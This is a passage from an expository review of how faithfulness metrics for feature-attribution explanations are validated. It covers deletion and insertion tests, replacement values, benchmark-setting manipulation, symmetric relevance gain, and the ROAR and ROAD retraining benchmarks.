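This metric scores an explanation $e$ by how close it is to the one that $d$ produces. The gradient is near the bottom of the table above, but it would rank first on a metric that measured distance from the gradient. Nobody would accept that as evidence, and Zhou and Shah acknowledge that the reasoning looks circular. But researchers do use deletion rank correlation, which has almost the same relationship to occlusion. So ranking first on a metric counts in a method's favour only to the extent that someone has justified the metric's definition of importance on other grounds. Zhou and Shah would prefer to test whether explanations measurably affect practical work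 such as finding spurious patterns or auditing fairness, though they add that recent studies cast doubt on whether explanations help with these tasks.

### Testing the reply to circularity

Zhou and Shah defend their search method, which is circular by design, by arguing that a metric good enough to judge methods should be good enough to optimise. The standard objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. Zhou and Shah therefore looked for signs that the search had exploited the metric or the model.

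If the search had merely overfitted to its target, it should have done badly on other metrics, but it did not. It came first on the fraction of words that must be removed before the model changes its decision, with 25.2% against 28.1% for LIME. LIME was slightly ahead on how often removing the top word alone changes the decision (25.5% against 25.0%) and clearly ahead on deletion rank correlation (0.527 against 0.438). A fourth metric ranked random scores first, and Zhou and Shah discarded it as flawed. However, all of these metrics delete words from the same texts and measure the effect on the same output, so they could hardly reveal a problem with deletion as a definition of importance.

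The search might also have exploited quirks of the model by picking words that happen to matter in one odd fragment of a sentence. If so, its advantage should vanish when the ranking changes slightly. When Zhou and Shah added random noise to the rankings, the search's scores fell a little faster than the other methods' on two metrics, including comprehensiveness, but stayed ahead on both even after many words had changed places. They also compared the explanations with human ratings of how positive or negative each word is, and only LIME matched the ratings more closely than the search did. This is evidence of plausibility, but it bears on fidelity only if the classifier relies on the words that people consider emotional.

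The most informative test used known answers. Zhou and Shah assigned random labels to the reviews, planted a clue that predicted the new label, and retrained the classifier so that it had to use the clue. The clue was an added word, an added sentence or a systematic swap of common words, and it appeared either in both classes or in only one. Precision is the share of clue words among the explanation's top-ranked words:

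| Planted clue | Beam search | LIME | SHAP | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word, both classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Word, one class | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Sentence, both classes | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Sentence, one class | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Swapped words, both classes | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Swapped words, one class | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

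The search beats LIME on the target it optimises, 0.720 to 0.649, but averaged over the six rows the two tie at 0.79, with SHAP close behind at 0.77. The search wins outright in only one row, and Zhou and Shah attribute that win to a match between this kind of clue and the way comprehensiveness and sufficiency work. Their results show that optimising these metrics need not produce bad explanations, but not that a higher score on the target means a more faithful explanation, at least among methods that already score well.

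Other researchers have since optimised such metrics for images. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an explanation method directly on deletion and insertion, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises the area under both curves. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that neither metric constrains what happens inside the network. A high insertion score shows that the kept pixels are enough to produce the output, but the network may compute that output differently from how it does on the full image.

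### Every explanation fails somewhere

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain these overlaps in general terms. They show that eight common methods all fit a simple model $g$, usually a linear one, to the complicated model $f$ on altered versions of the input $x_0$. The methods differ in the loss $\ell$, a formula for how poorly $g$ matches $f$, and in the neighbourhood, which is the set of altered versions with their probabilities. Occlusion removes one feature at a time, LIME and SHAP remove many subsets of features, with different weights, and the gradient adds a tiny amount of noise.

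From this Han and colleagues derive a "no free lunch" theorem. Its premises are as follows. The loss must be zero only where $f$ and $g$ agree. The simple models form a class $G$, such as all linear functions, and the distance from $f$ to that class is the largest error that even the best simple model makes somewhere:

$$d(f,G)=\min_{g\in G}\;\max_{x}\;\ell(f,g,x)$$

The theorem states that for any explanation $g^*$ from $G$, however well it fits its own neighbourhood, $x_0$ has another neighbourhood on which the largest error of $g^*$ is at least $d(f,G)$.

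The proof defines the new neighbourhood as the straight line from $x_0$ to the point in the input space where $g^*$ is furthest from $f$. The error at that point is at least $d(f,G)$, because every member of $G$ has a worst-case error of at least that much. The neighbourhood therefore contains an error of at least $d(f,G)$.

The one-input model from earlier, $1-e^{-5x}$ between 0 and 1, illustrates this. Every straight line is at least 0.24 away from this curve somewhere, so $d(f,G)$ is 0.24 if the loss is the absolute error. The gradient at $x=1$ gives a nearly flat line, which is off by only 0.001 for the effect of moving from 1 to 0.9 but by 0.96 at $x=0$. Occlusion gives the line that joins the two ends of the curve. This line is exact at $x=0$, but it predicts a change of 0.099 for the move from 1 to 0.9, when the true change is 0.004. The gradient would therefore rank first in a test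 that makes small changes to the input, and occlusion would rank first in a test that removes it.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. If $f$ is itself linear, $d(f,G)$ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. The second neighbourhood may also include inputs that no benchmark would use. And because the theorem covers one explanation at a time, it does not prove that the ranking of two methods must reverse.

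Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 national statistics, explained 100 predictions, and altered the features that each method ranked highest or lowest. When they set features to zero, LIME, SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did best. They found the same split with other networks and with data on home loans, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves a related result for linear models. The gradient's poor score of 0.218 in Zhou and Shah's table therefore means that it is a bad guide to the effect of removing whole words, which it is not meant to describe.

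Han and colleagues suggest choosing methods by whether they recover the weights when the model is linear. On continuous data, the gradient does, while occlusion and SHAP return each weight multiplied by its input. But that product also correctly describes a linear model, since it gives each feature's contribution to the output. The rule therefore favors one definition of importance, as the metrics do.

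### A shared ablation in a database study

A recent example is *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026), which compares four methods of explaining models that use databases of linked tables to predict, for example, a Formula 1 driver's average finishing position over the next two months. Three of the methods, occlusion of whole columns and two ways of estimating Shapley values, blank out a column by filling it with its mean, median or most common value, depending on the type of data. The fourth, Mask Learning, looks for a small set of columns that together preserve the predictions, and blanks out the others by mixing in values from random rows.

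Levi-Yosefi and colleagues point out that the fidelity test filled columns in the same way as the first three methods. Those three often had similar fidelity scores, and Mask Learning often differed. In one task on clinical trials, however, Mask Learning and a Shapley method had nearly the same fidelity even though they chose noticeably different columns. It's hard to tell how much the shared filling contributed to the overall pattern, because Mask Learning also has a different goal and often gives many columns the same top score. Repeating the fidelity test with values from random rows would help to separate these causes.

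The study advises that column occlusion can often replace Shapley values, because it produces similar rankings and ran a median of 9.3 times faster than the quicker Shapley method. This is sound advice for someone who already wants Shapley values computed with this filling. The agreement is weaker evidence that the rankings are right, because all three methods blank out columns identically and can make the same mistake.

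### Scoring explanations by the predictors they induce

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose a metric that measures how well a model's predictions can be rebuilt from an explanation, without removing any features. They argue that this rebuilding should be possible if the explanation correctly describes how the model uses its inputs. They turn each explanation into one curve per feature, which gives the feature's effect at each of its values. To predict the output for a new row, they read the effect off each curve and add up the results. The score is $R^2$, which is 1 if the sums match the model's outputs perfectly and 0 if they do no better than always predicting the average output.

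One of the methods Selbæk and Hammer compare, partial dependence, already produces such curves. For each value of a feature, it gives the model's average output when the feature is set to that value in every row. SHAP and LIME give separate scores for every row, so they average the scores of rows with similar feature values. On 13 real datasets, SHAP scored 0.798, partial dependence 0.702 and LIME 0.540. Shuffling the values within each curve pushed all the scores below zero, so the metric depends on the explanations' content.

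This removes the overlap with occlusion and related methods but creates one with partial dependence. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are statistically independent, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best possible approximation of the model by a sum of one-feature curves. Their metric scores such sums, so partial dependence is guaranteed to win under independence, much as occlusion wins on deletion rank correlation. On each of five artificial datasets with independent features, SHAP scored slightly worse than partial dependence. The metric also cannot reward an explanation for describing how features interact, because a sum of one-feature curves cannot represent interactions.

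Real features are rarely independent, so the theorem does not determine the ranking on real data. SHAP beat partial dependence on 12 of the 13 real datasets, possibly helped by the extra averaging step. As a control, Selbæk and Hammer put the model's own outputs through the same averaging, without any explanation, and got 0.781, against 0.805 for partial dependence and 0.823 for SHAP. They conclude that SHAP's advantage comes from its scores rather than the averaging. But for this comparison they let each curve be rescaled to fit the model, and the rescaling alone cut SHAP's lead over partial dependence from 0.096 to 0.018 and raised LIME from 0.540 to 0.762. Much of the original ranking therefore reflected the size of the curves rather than their shape.

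They also warn against the shortcut of predicting the output for a new row by averaging the total SHAP scores of similar rows. Those totals are fixed by the model's output, so the shortcut just averages the model's outputs, and made-up scores with the same totals would do equally well.

Finally, Selbæk and Hammer tested the metrics themselves by deliberately damaging explanations and checking how often each metric ranked the intact version higher. Their own metric did so 96.7% of the time, and an older metric, which correlates scores with the effect of removing random groups of features, did so 98.0% of the time. Infidelity ranked the intact explanation above a shuffled one only 35% of the time. Selbæk and Hammer concede a "structural affinity" between this test and some of the metrics, since it damages the curves from which those metrics are computed. They argue that this cannot excuse a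 metric that ranks the shuffled version higher.

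## Test settings that decide which method wins

A metric's formula does not specify all of its settings. For a deletion test, the evaluator must also choose what replaces the removed features, how many features to remove at each step, and in what order to remove them. A very small model is enough to show that one of these choices can decide which method wins.

Suppose a model computes $f = 3a + b + 2c$ and the input is $a=1$, $b=5$, $c=2$, so the output is 12. The gradient scores the features 3, 1 and 2, so a deletion test of the gradient removes $a$, then $c$, then $b$. Gradient times input scores them 3, 5 and 4, so its test removes them in the opposite order. The deletion score is the mean output over all the steps, and lower is better.

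| What "removing" a feature means | Explanation | Output after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting it to zero | Gradient | 12, 9, 5, 0 | 6.5 |
| Setting it to zero | Gradient times input | 12, 7, 3, 0 | **5.5** |
| Lowering it by one unit | Gradient | 12, 9, 7, 6 | **8.5** |
| Lowering it by one unit | Gradient times input | 12, 11, 9, 6 | 9.5 |

The gradient gives each feature's weight, and gradient times input gives its contribution. Both explanations are exactly right about the model, but the winner changes because setting a feature to zero tests contributions and lowering it by one unit tests weights. People want to know both, so this reversal alone is not evidence of bias. On images, though, evaluators mostly choose between options such as noise and blur, and hardly anyone has a question about the model that depends on that choice.

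Tomsett and colleagues found conflicting rankings in 2019, and Sturmfels and colleagues found a hint of the same problem in 2020. By 2022, *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues) treated such conflicts as a known defect of these tests. Hsieh and colleagues' robustness metrics don't use fixed replacement values, but their results depend on a search algorithm instead.

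### Eleven ways to remove a pixel

Picard and colleagues ran the broadest test of replacement values in *Back to the Baseline*. They used over 15 attribution methods to explain the predictions of a ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on more than 2,000 photographs. The classifier was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then computed deletion scores with different replacements for the removed pixels. Their full list has eleven replacements. Some fill the removed pixels with a single colour (black, a random colour, or the mean or median of the data) and others with random noise. Two shuffle pixels, either locally or across the whole image, and two scramble the image's frequencies.

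The deletion ranking depended heavily on the replacement, and Picard and colleagues conclude that an evaluator could choose a replacement to favour a particular method. They found the same with a vision transformer, a different kind of network, using nine replacements and 6,000 explanations. Most of these replacements are alternatives meant to serve the same purpose, which makes the result more worrying than the reversal in the small linear model.

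They also prove that the winner can change even without a deep network. Their first proposition covers any linear model and a test that sets removed features to zero. Removing feature $i$ then lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, its weight times its value. An early removal also lowers the output at every later step, so the explanation that ranks the largest products first gets the best deletion score. Gradient times input does this, as do occlusion, integrated gradients and RISE (which hides random parts of the image and scores a pixel by the average output when that pixel is visible).

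The second proposition states that the gradient and SmoothGrad get the best deletion score when the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each "removed" feature. The printed version has a sign error. The noise averages +0.5, so "removing" a feature with a positive weight raises the output, and removing the features with the largest weights first produces the worst deletion score. In the example above, the gradient would score 13.75 on average and gradient times input 13.25. Subtracting the noise makes the proposition true, with 10.25 for the gradient and 10.75 for gradient times input. The error does not affect the wider conclusion, because the best removal order still depends only on the weights when the test uses noise of either sign, and only on the products of weight and input when it sets features to zero.

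In their experiments, however, Picard and colleagues filled pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them, and neither proposition covers that case. The general rule for a linear model is simple. If the test replaces feature $i$ with the value $r_i$, each removal lowers the output by

$$w_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

and the best explanation is the one that ranks features by this quantity. Occlusion with the same replacement values reports exactly this quantity. On linear models, then, an evaluator who picks the replacement value has also picked the version of occlusion that will win. The authors expect something similar in deep networks, but there the effect of a replacement is much harder to predict, and their evidence is the instability itself.

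### Insertion looks steadier

Insertion starts with an image in which every pixel has been replaced and restores the most important pixels first. In a test with 14,000 explanations on the ResNet50, its rankings changed much less across the eleven replacements than deletion's did. This is surprising because, in the linear case, the methods that are best for deletion are also best for insertion, so insertion should depend just as much on the replacement.

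Picard and colleagues suspected that the early images in an insertion test are so strange that they outweigh the differences between replacements. To measure strangeness, they compared the network's internal representation of each image with that of the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from a few steps on fairly normal images. They argue that insertion mainly rewards explanations that get the network back to familiar images in the fewest steps, so its stability is not evidence that it is reliable.

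The 80% figures are shares of the total score, so they don't show where the differences between methods arise, and those differences determine the ranking. A deletion curve starts high and falls, so nearly intact images supply much of the score for any explanation. At the first step, before anything has been removed, all methods have the same output, so that step adds to every score without separating them. The diagnosis could still be right. The stability was also less general than it first appeared, since for the vision transformer, insertion depended more on the replacement than it did for the ResNet50.

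### The search for a neutral replacement

Picard and colleagues set two requirements for a good replacement. It should remove information, which they measured by how far the network's raw class scores fall, and it should keep the image close to the training distribution. None of the existing replacements they tested did both. The more information a replacement removed, the further the images moved from the training distribution.

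They also tested the ResNet50 on images made entirely of replacement pixels. For most types of replacement, the network confidently predicted some class. A patch that looks empty to a person can therefore act as evidence for a class, and a deletion test that pastes in such patches adds evidence while it removes pixels.

Generative models can fill the gap left by removed pixels realistically, but they can also restore the evidence the test was meant to remove. In one counterexample, a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct explanation marks the snow, so the test removes it, and the generative model uses the rest of the image to paint it back in. The classifier's output hardly changes, so the correct explanation gets a bad score. (BERT caused the same problem in the "hot air balloons" example by restoring the missing word.) In another example, two explanations marked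 very different pixels, one of them in a random pattern, but the generative model rebuilt almost the same picture from both, so they would have received the same deletion score.

Picard and colleagues propose their own replacement image, computed separately for each network. An optimiser adjusts an image until the activity in the network's second-to-last layer is as close to zero as possible, so that the last layer has almost nothing to base a decision on. It does this while keeping the average ImageNet mix of coarse and fine detail, which makes the image look less artificial. They report that this replacement removes information more effectively than existing ones and stays closer to the training data. They plot the improvement but don't give its size as a number, and they don't rank any methods with the new replacement, so it is unclear whether it would make rankings more trustworthy. They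 acknowledge that the optimiser may miss the best image.

If every study had to use the same recipe, even an imperfect one, authors could no longer choose a replacement that makes their own method look good. The recipe would still suit some methods better than others, but the people whose methods were competing would not have chosen it.

### Choosing the settings to get a winner

*From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) treats choosing favourable settings as an attack on the benchmark. The attacker wants a certain method to win and may only use settings that other researchers already use. The paper allows three step sizes, three replacements for deleted pixels (two kinds of noise, and blur) and a choice of whether to rescale the explanation's scores, which makes 18 combinations. If the rescaling keeps the pixels in the same order, it can't affect a deletion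 score, so the attacker has only nine distinct combinations.

Three methods competed. Saliency is another name for the gradient, usually with its sign dropped. Kernel SHAP estimates SHAP scores by sampling. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and passes it back through the network, dividing it among the inputs layer by layer. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, switching from uniform noise to blur was enough to change the winner (lower is better):

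| Removed pixels become | LRP | Saliency | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| uniform noise | 25.19 | **20.23** | 23.94 |
| blurred | **19.31** | 22.96 | 24.87 |

LRP moved from last place to first. A paper proposing LRP could have reported the bottom row, and a paper proposing Saliency could have reported the top row, and neither would have needed to defend an unusual choice.

The clearest case was PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays, of which they used 500. Here the attacker could make any of the three methods win:

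| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Saliency | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting settings) | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Saliency | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

Saliency and Kernel SHAP each beat the other by about 2%, and the tables include no margins of error, so chance could have decided which one won. LRP's drop from first place to a distant third is much less likely to be due to chance.

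Only scores in the same row are comparable. They seem to be sums over the steps of the test, so a test with more steps gives every method a higher score. When Wickstrøm and colleagues looked for the settings that most improved each method's score, they cut all three ImageNet scores to less than a third of their starting values (LRP's fell from 129.61 to 41.48). Much of that drop probably comes from removing more pixels at a time, which takes fewer steps. A reader who compared deletion scores from two papers with different step sizes could likewise mistake the effect of step size for a difference in explanation quality.

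The attack did not always succeed. On 100 ImageNet photographs, Saliency came first with the starting settings and stayed first in all three attempts. Settings chosen to favour Kernel SHAP shrank Saliency's lead to almost nothing (74.21 against 74.66) but did not reverse it. Saliency also stayed first throughout on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. So some wins survive a change of settings, at least within a short list of common ones, but readers can't tell whether a result would survive if the study ran only one combination.

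### Averaging over the settings

The remedy that Wickstrøm and colleagues propose, Mean Resilience Rank, is to run every combination and average the ranks. With $M$ methods and a set of settings $A$, let $R_m(s)$ be the rank of method $m$ under setting $s$, counting from 0 for the best. Then

$$r_m=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{s\in A}\frac{R_m(s)}{M}$$

and a lower average is better. Applied to just the two MNIST rows above, this gives Saliency (first and second) 0.17, LRP (last and first) 0.33 and Kernel SHAP (second and last) 0.50. Saliency wins because it did reasonably well both times.

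The average depends on which settings are on the list. Suppose the evaluator adds two more kinds of blur, and both rank the methods as the original blur did. Saliency's average rises to 0.25 and LRP's falls to 0.17, so LRP now wins. Wickstrøm and colleagues warn that a badly chosen list could make manipulation easier because it offers more settings to adjust.

The result also depends on which other methods are included. If Kernel SHAP is removed from the two-row example, Saliency and LRP tie with one win each. Saliency led only because Kernel SHAP ranked between the other two under noise and below both under blur.

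Another drawback is that every method must be tested on every combination of settings, so 18 tests replace one, and each new setting adds more. The ranks are relative to the competing methods, so a value of 0.3 on one task can't be compared with 0.3 on another. An average over several datasets can also hide that a method suits one kind of image and not another, so the authors advise reporting each dataset separately too.

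The paper's averages conflict with its other results, and it does not explain why. Over all four datasets, LRP came first with 0.29, followed by Kernel SHAP with 0.31 and Saliency with 0.41. But Saliency came last on ImageNet and FashionMNIST, even though it had won every individual comparison the paper prints for those two datasets. LRP's average on FashionMNIST is 0.33 with a standard deviation of zero, which would mean second place under every setting, yet the paper's other tables put it third under the starting settings. Averaging may still be a sound idea, but these numbers can't establish which of the three methods is best.

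### Removing from both ends

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) tried to find a single score that gives the same ranking whatever replaces the removed patches. They first measured how much the rankings disagreed, using 100 ImageNet photographs. They combined five replacements, four patch sizes and two versions of the ResNet50 into 40 setups, and ranked six explanation methods and a random one under each. They got 17 different rankings when they removed the most important patches first, and 23 when they removed the least important first.

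They illustrate the disagreement with three of the methods and two of the replacements, patches from a random training image and patches painted in by a diffusion model (a type of image generator):

| Replacement | Removed first | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random training image | most important | Integrated gradients | LRP | Saliency |
| Random training image | least important | LRP | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
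| Diffusion model | most important | LRP | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | least important | Integrated gradients | LRP | Saliency |

Integrated gradients ranks first twice and last twice. In the setups where replacements damaged the image most, the random explanation consistently beat established methods, whether the most or least important parts were removed first.

Blücher and colleagues trace much of this to the curve for a random explanation. Let $B$ be the mean output when patches are removed in random order. When a test removes the most important patches first, a good method's mean output should fall below $B$, by at most $B$. When a test removes the least important first, it should stay above $B$, by at most $1-B$. If the replacement is harsh and $B$ is 0.1, the most-important-first test can separate good methods from random ones by at most 0.1, while the other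 test can separate them by up to 0.9. A gentle replacement reverses this. In their data, the spread between methods had a correlation with $B$ of 0.88 when the most important patches were removed first and −0.92 when the least important were.

They therefore subtract one score from the other. With MIF for the mean output when the most influential features go first and LIF for the mean when the least influential do, the symmetric relevance gain is

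$$\text{SRG}=\text{LIF}-\text{MIF}=(\text{LIF}-B)+(B-\text{MIF})$$

$B$ cancels out, so the maximum is always 1 and a random explanation scores zero on average. When both tests use the same replacement, the score equals insertion minus deletion, which Zhou and Shah's beam search also optimised. Across the 40 setups, the number of different rankings fell to 7, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods low in the ranking. The score also varied less across setups. For LRP, its variance was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the two tests separately.

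The new score also let Blücher and colleagues estimate how much a method gains from sharing its replacement with the test. In a test that filled gaps from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values computed with the same filling scored 0.47. Shapley values computed with the least suitable filling they tried scored 0.40, still ahead of the best competitor, LRP, at 0.35. Matching the filling therefore added 0.07 but did not change which method won. This is one of the few direct measurements of favouring, and it suggests that the effect can be real but smaller than the differences between methods, though it comes from only one network and one patch size. In the same comparison, dropping the signs of its scores, a routine processing choice, raised gradient times input from 0.05 to 0.19, twice the gain from matching.

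SRG doesn't resolve every disagreement about settings. In the three-feature model at the start of this section, gradient times input has an SRG of +1 and the gradient has −1 if removing a feature means setting it to zero. The two values swap if removal means lowering the feature by one unit. (These are differences in the model's raw output, so the maximum of 1 doesn't apply.) Under each definition, both removal orders already gave the same winner, so subtracting one order's score from the other's could not change it. SRG corrects for how quickly a replacement degrades the image as a whole, but not for replacements that affect different features differently.

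That may be why Picard and colleagues got a contrary result. They computed SRG for 12 attribution methods with ten replacements, again on 14,000 explanations, and found that the ranking still depended on the replacement, about as much as it did with deletion and insertion. They attribute the discrepancy to Blücher and colleagues' choice of replacements, none of which, in their view, removes a lot of information. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because Blücher and colleagues did include patches from random training images, and the network's confidence fell steeply with those.

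The two experiments differ in other ways that could explain their different results. Picard and colleagues compared twice as many methods, so more close pairs could swap places. Two of the five replacements in the earlier study rebuild the missing part from its surroundings, while none of the later study's replacements do. To measure stability, one study counts distinct rankings and the other plots how the ranks move. Finding out which difference is responsible would require running the same methods with both sets of replacements. For now, SRG looks like an improvement on using either removal order alone, but the claim that it gives consistent rankings under *any* replacement has failed its main outside test.

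### How authors choose their tests

Flexible settings do the most harm when the people who choose them are also comparing their own method against others. They have many metrics to choose from. Of the 362 publications that Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed, 75 propose or adapt a metric that removes or alters features in the order given by the explanation, and the review found no consensus on when to use which metric.

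The incentive is also common. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new explanation method, 17% proposed a new metric, and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. A typical paper in this field therefore presents a new method, and more than half of the papers in the sample report faithfulness tests that their own authors selected or designed.

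Nobody appears to have counted how often authors test a new method only on metrics or settings they chose themselves, or how often such a method keeps its rank when somebody else changes the settings. Blücher and colleagues write that studies usually run a single setup for practical reasons, and Wickstrøm and colleagues say that using a single replacement is common, but neither group gives a count. Kim and colleagues used a matching metric for input marginalisation, but one example can't show how common the practice is. It also isn't evidence of bad faith, because researchers often copy their settings from earlier papers, which can favour a method without anyone having planned it.

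Better reporting would help readers spot the problem. In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova reviewed eleven surveys of the field and found that few metrics come with any analysis of their sensitivity to settings, and that authors rarely acknowledge disagreements between metrics. They propose a standard card for each new metric, with an entry for "gaming risk", which describes how a method could score well without being any better. Their completed card for the deletion metric gives the example of a method that could pick pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural, so that the model's confidence drops for the wrong reason.

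The card is meant for papers that introduce a metric, so papers that introduce a method and choose from existing metrics would not have to fill one in. By Moshkovitz and colleagues' figures, new methods are more than four times as common as new metrics. A more direct check would be to rerun published comparisons under settings the original papers did not use and count how many winners stay in first place. The 18 combinations listed by Wickstrøm and colleagues and the 40 setups of Blücher and colleagues would be reasonable starting points.

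## Scores measured on inputs unlike the training data

Whatever its settings, a deletion test runs the model on out-of-distribution inputs, such as photographs with grey patches or sentences with gaps. The argument that this biases benchmarks has four steps:

1. A model's output may mean little on inputs unlike its training data.
2. Removing features produces such inputs.
3. A drop in output can therefore have two causes, lost information and the strangeness of the input.
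4. How strange the input becomes depends on which features go. An explanation can therefore score well by marking features whose removal confuses the model, even if the model hardly relies on them.

Suppose a model gives the correct class of a photograph a probability of 0.90 (the numbers are invented). Removing the pixels that one explanation marks lowers the probability to 0.50, with 0.30 of the drop due to lost information and 0.10 due to the altered image being unlike the training data. A second explanation marks pixels that matter little but whose removal leaves a confusing pattern. Removing them lowers the probability to 0.35, with 0.05 of the drop due to lost information and 0.50 due to the unfamiliar image. The second explanation scores better on the deletion test because removing its pixels lowers the probability more.

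Strong evidence supports the third step. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet50 that classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly classified only 0.5% of the damaged ones correctly. But a new network trained on damaged photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there. Lost information accounts for about 13 points of the 76-point drop. The fourth step requires strangeness to differ between explanations, which this experiment does not show because the pixels were chosen at random.

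### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a benchmark called ROAR ("remove and retrain") to separate the two causes. The evaluator computes an explanation for every training and test image and replaces the 10% of pixels ranked most important in each with the average colour. The evaluator then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and uses its accuracy on the altered test images as the score. The evaluator repeats this for 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels. Since the new network was trained on images with filled-in pixels, those pixels should no longer cause errors just by being unfamiliar, and a good explanation should make accuracy fall steeply.

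Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of explanation methods on three collections of photographs and trained five networks for each setting. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a version of the gradient that blocks negative signals passing back through the network) all did worse than random importance scores, at every removal level and on all three collections. They also did no better than an edge detector. Without retraining, the same three methods had appeared to work. SmoothGrad also did worse than random scores, but two closely related methods did much better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not say why these two did so well.

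### What a retrained network can and cannot show

ROAR scores a different network from the one the explanations describe. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. When accuracy does not fall, the result is ambiguous.

ROAR can give an accurate explanation the worst possible score when features are redundant. Suppose that two features both equal the correct label and that the trained model uses only the first. An accurate explanation marks the first feature. ROAR removes it and trains a new model, which uses the second feature and is still right every time. The accurate explanation therefore gets the same score as one that marks the feature the original model did not use. Hooker and colleagues reply that testing several removal levels would reveal a sudden fall in accuracy once every copy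 is gone. That would show that the features are redundant, but not which copy the original model used.

A second problem appears in the artificial data used to validate ROAR. Only four of its 16 features carried information about the label, but all 16 shared a common source of noise. The ROAR paper tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held until those 12 features were removed. The paper presents this result as a success for ROAR.

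However, a model can rely on a feature that is uninformative by itself. In a smaller version with three features, let $x_1=2z+n$, $x_2=z+n$ and $x_3=n$, where $n$ is large shared noise and the task is to tell whether $z$ is positive. If each feature also has a little noise of its own, a least-squares model learns to compute roughly $x_1-x_3$, which cancels $n$ and leaves $2z$. Setting $x_3$ to zero ruins its predictions, but a model retrained without $x_3$ computes roughly $x_1-x_2$ instead and loses little accuracy. The deletion test correctly shows that the original model depends on $x_3$, which is the relevant result for explaining that model. ROAR correctly shows that the task can be done without $x_3$.

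### Information in the shape of the gap

Retraining also introduces a new source of error. Rong and colleagues' *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* describes a task in which the model must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, so ROAR paints over it, but the retrained network can still tell the side from the position of the painted area. Accuracy stays high, so the good explanation gets a bad score.

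They express this with mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask (the map of which pixels went) and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test should measure. The second term is the information in the mask, and the third offsets the second if the mask is hard to recover from the image. When every removed pixel has the same colour, the mask is easy to see, so the third term is close to zero and offsets almost none of the mask's information.

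The effect was large on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network that saw only the masks, with no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. These masks came from the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients.

ROAD, for "remove and debias", makes the mask harder to see. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving 1/6 to each direct neighbour and 1/12 to each diagonal one, and adds a little noise. Rong and colleagues compared the rankings of eight methods under different versions of the test:

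| Rankings compared | Rank correlation, single colour | Rank correlation, neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

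Retraining now made little difference to the ranking, so they dropped it, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

The ranking of four variants of integrated gradients depended on how the removed pixels were filled. When the most important pixels were removed first, the SmoothGrad version came last with a single colour but first with the neighbour average. The two variants that correspond to ROAR's winners came third and fourth with the neighbour average. This fits the explanation about masks. A mask that reveals the class keeps accuracy high, which hurts a method's score when the important pixels are removed first and helps it when the unimportant ones are. With a single colour, the SmoothGrad version came first when the unimportant pixels were removed first.

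The improved agreement is good evidence that the masks had distorted the earlier rankings. It is weaker evidence that the new ranking is correct, because both removal orders could share another bias. Similarly, Picard and colleagues found that insertion's steadier rankings on one network did not make it reliable.

### A preference for blurred explanations

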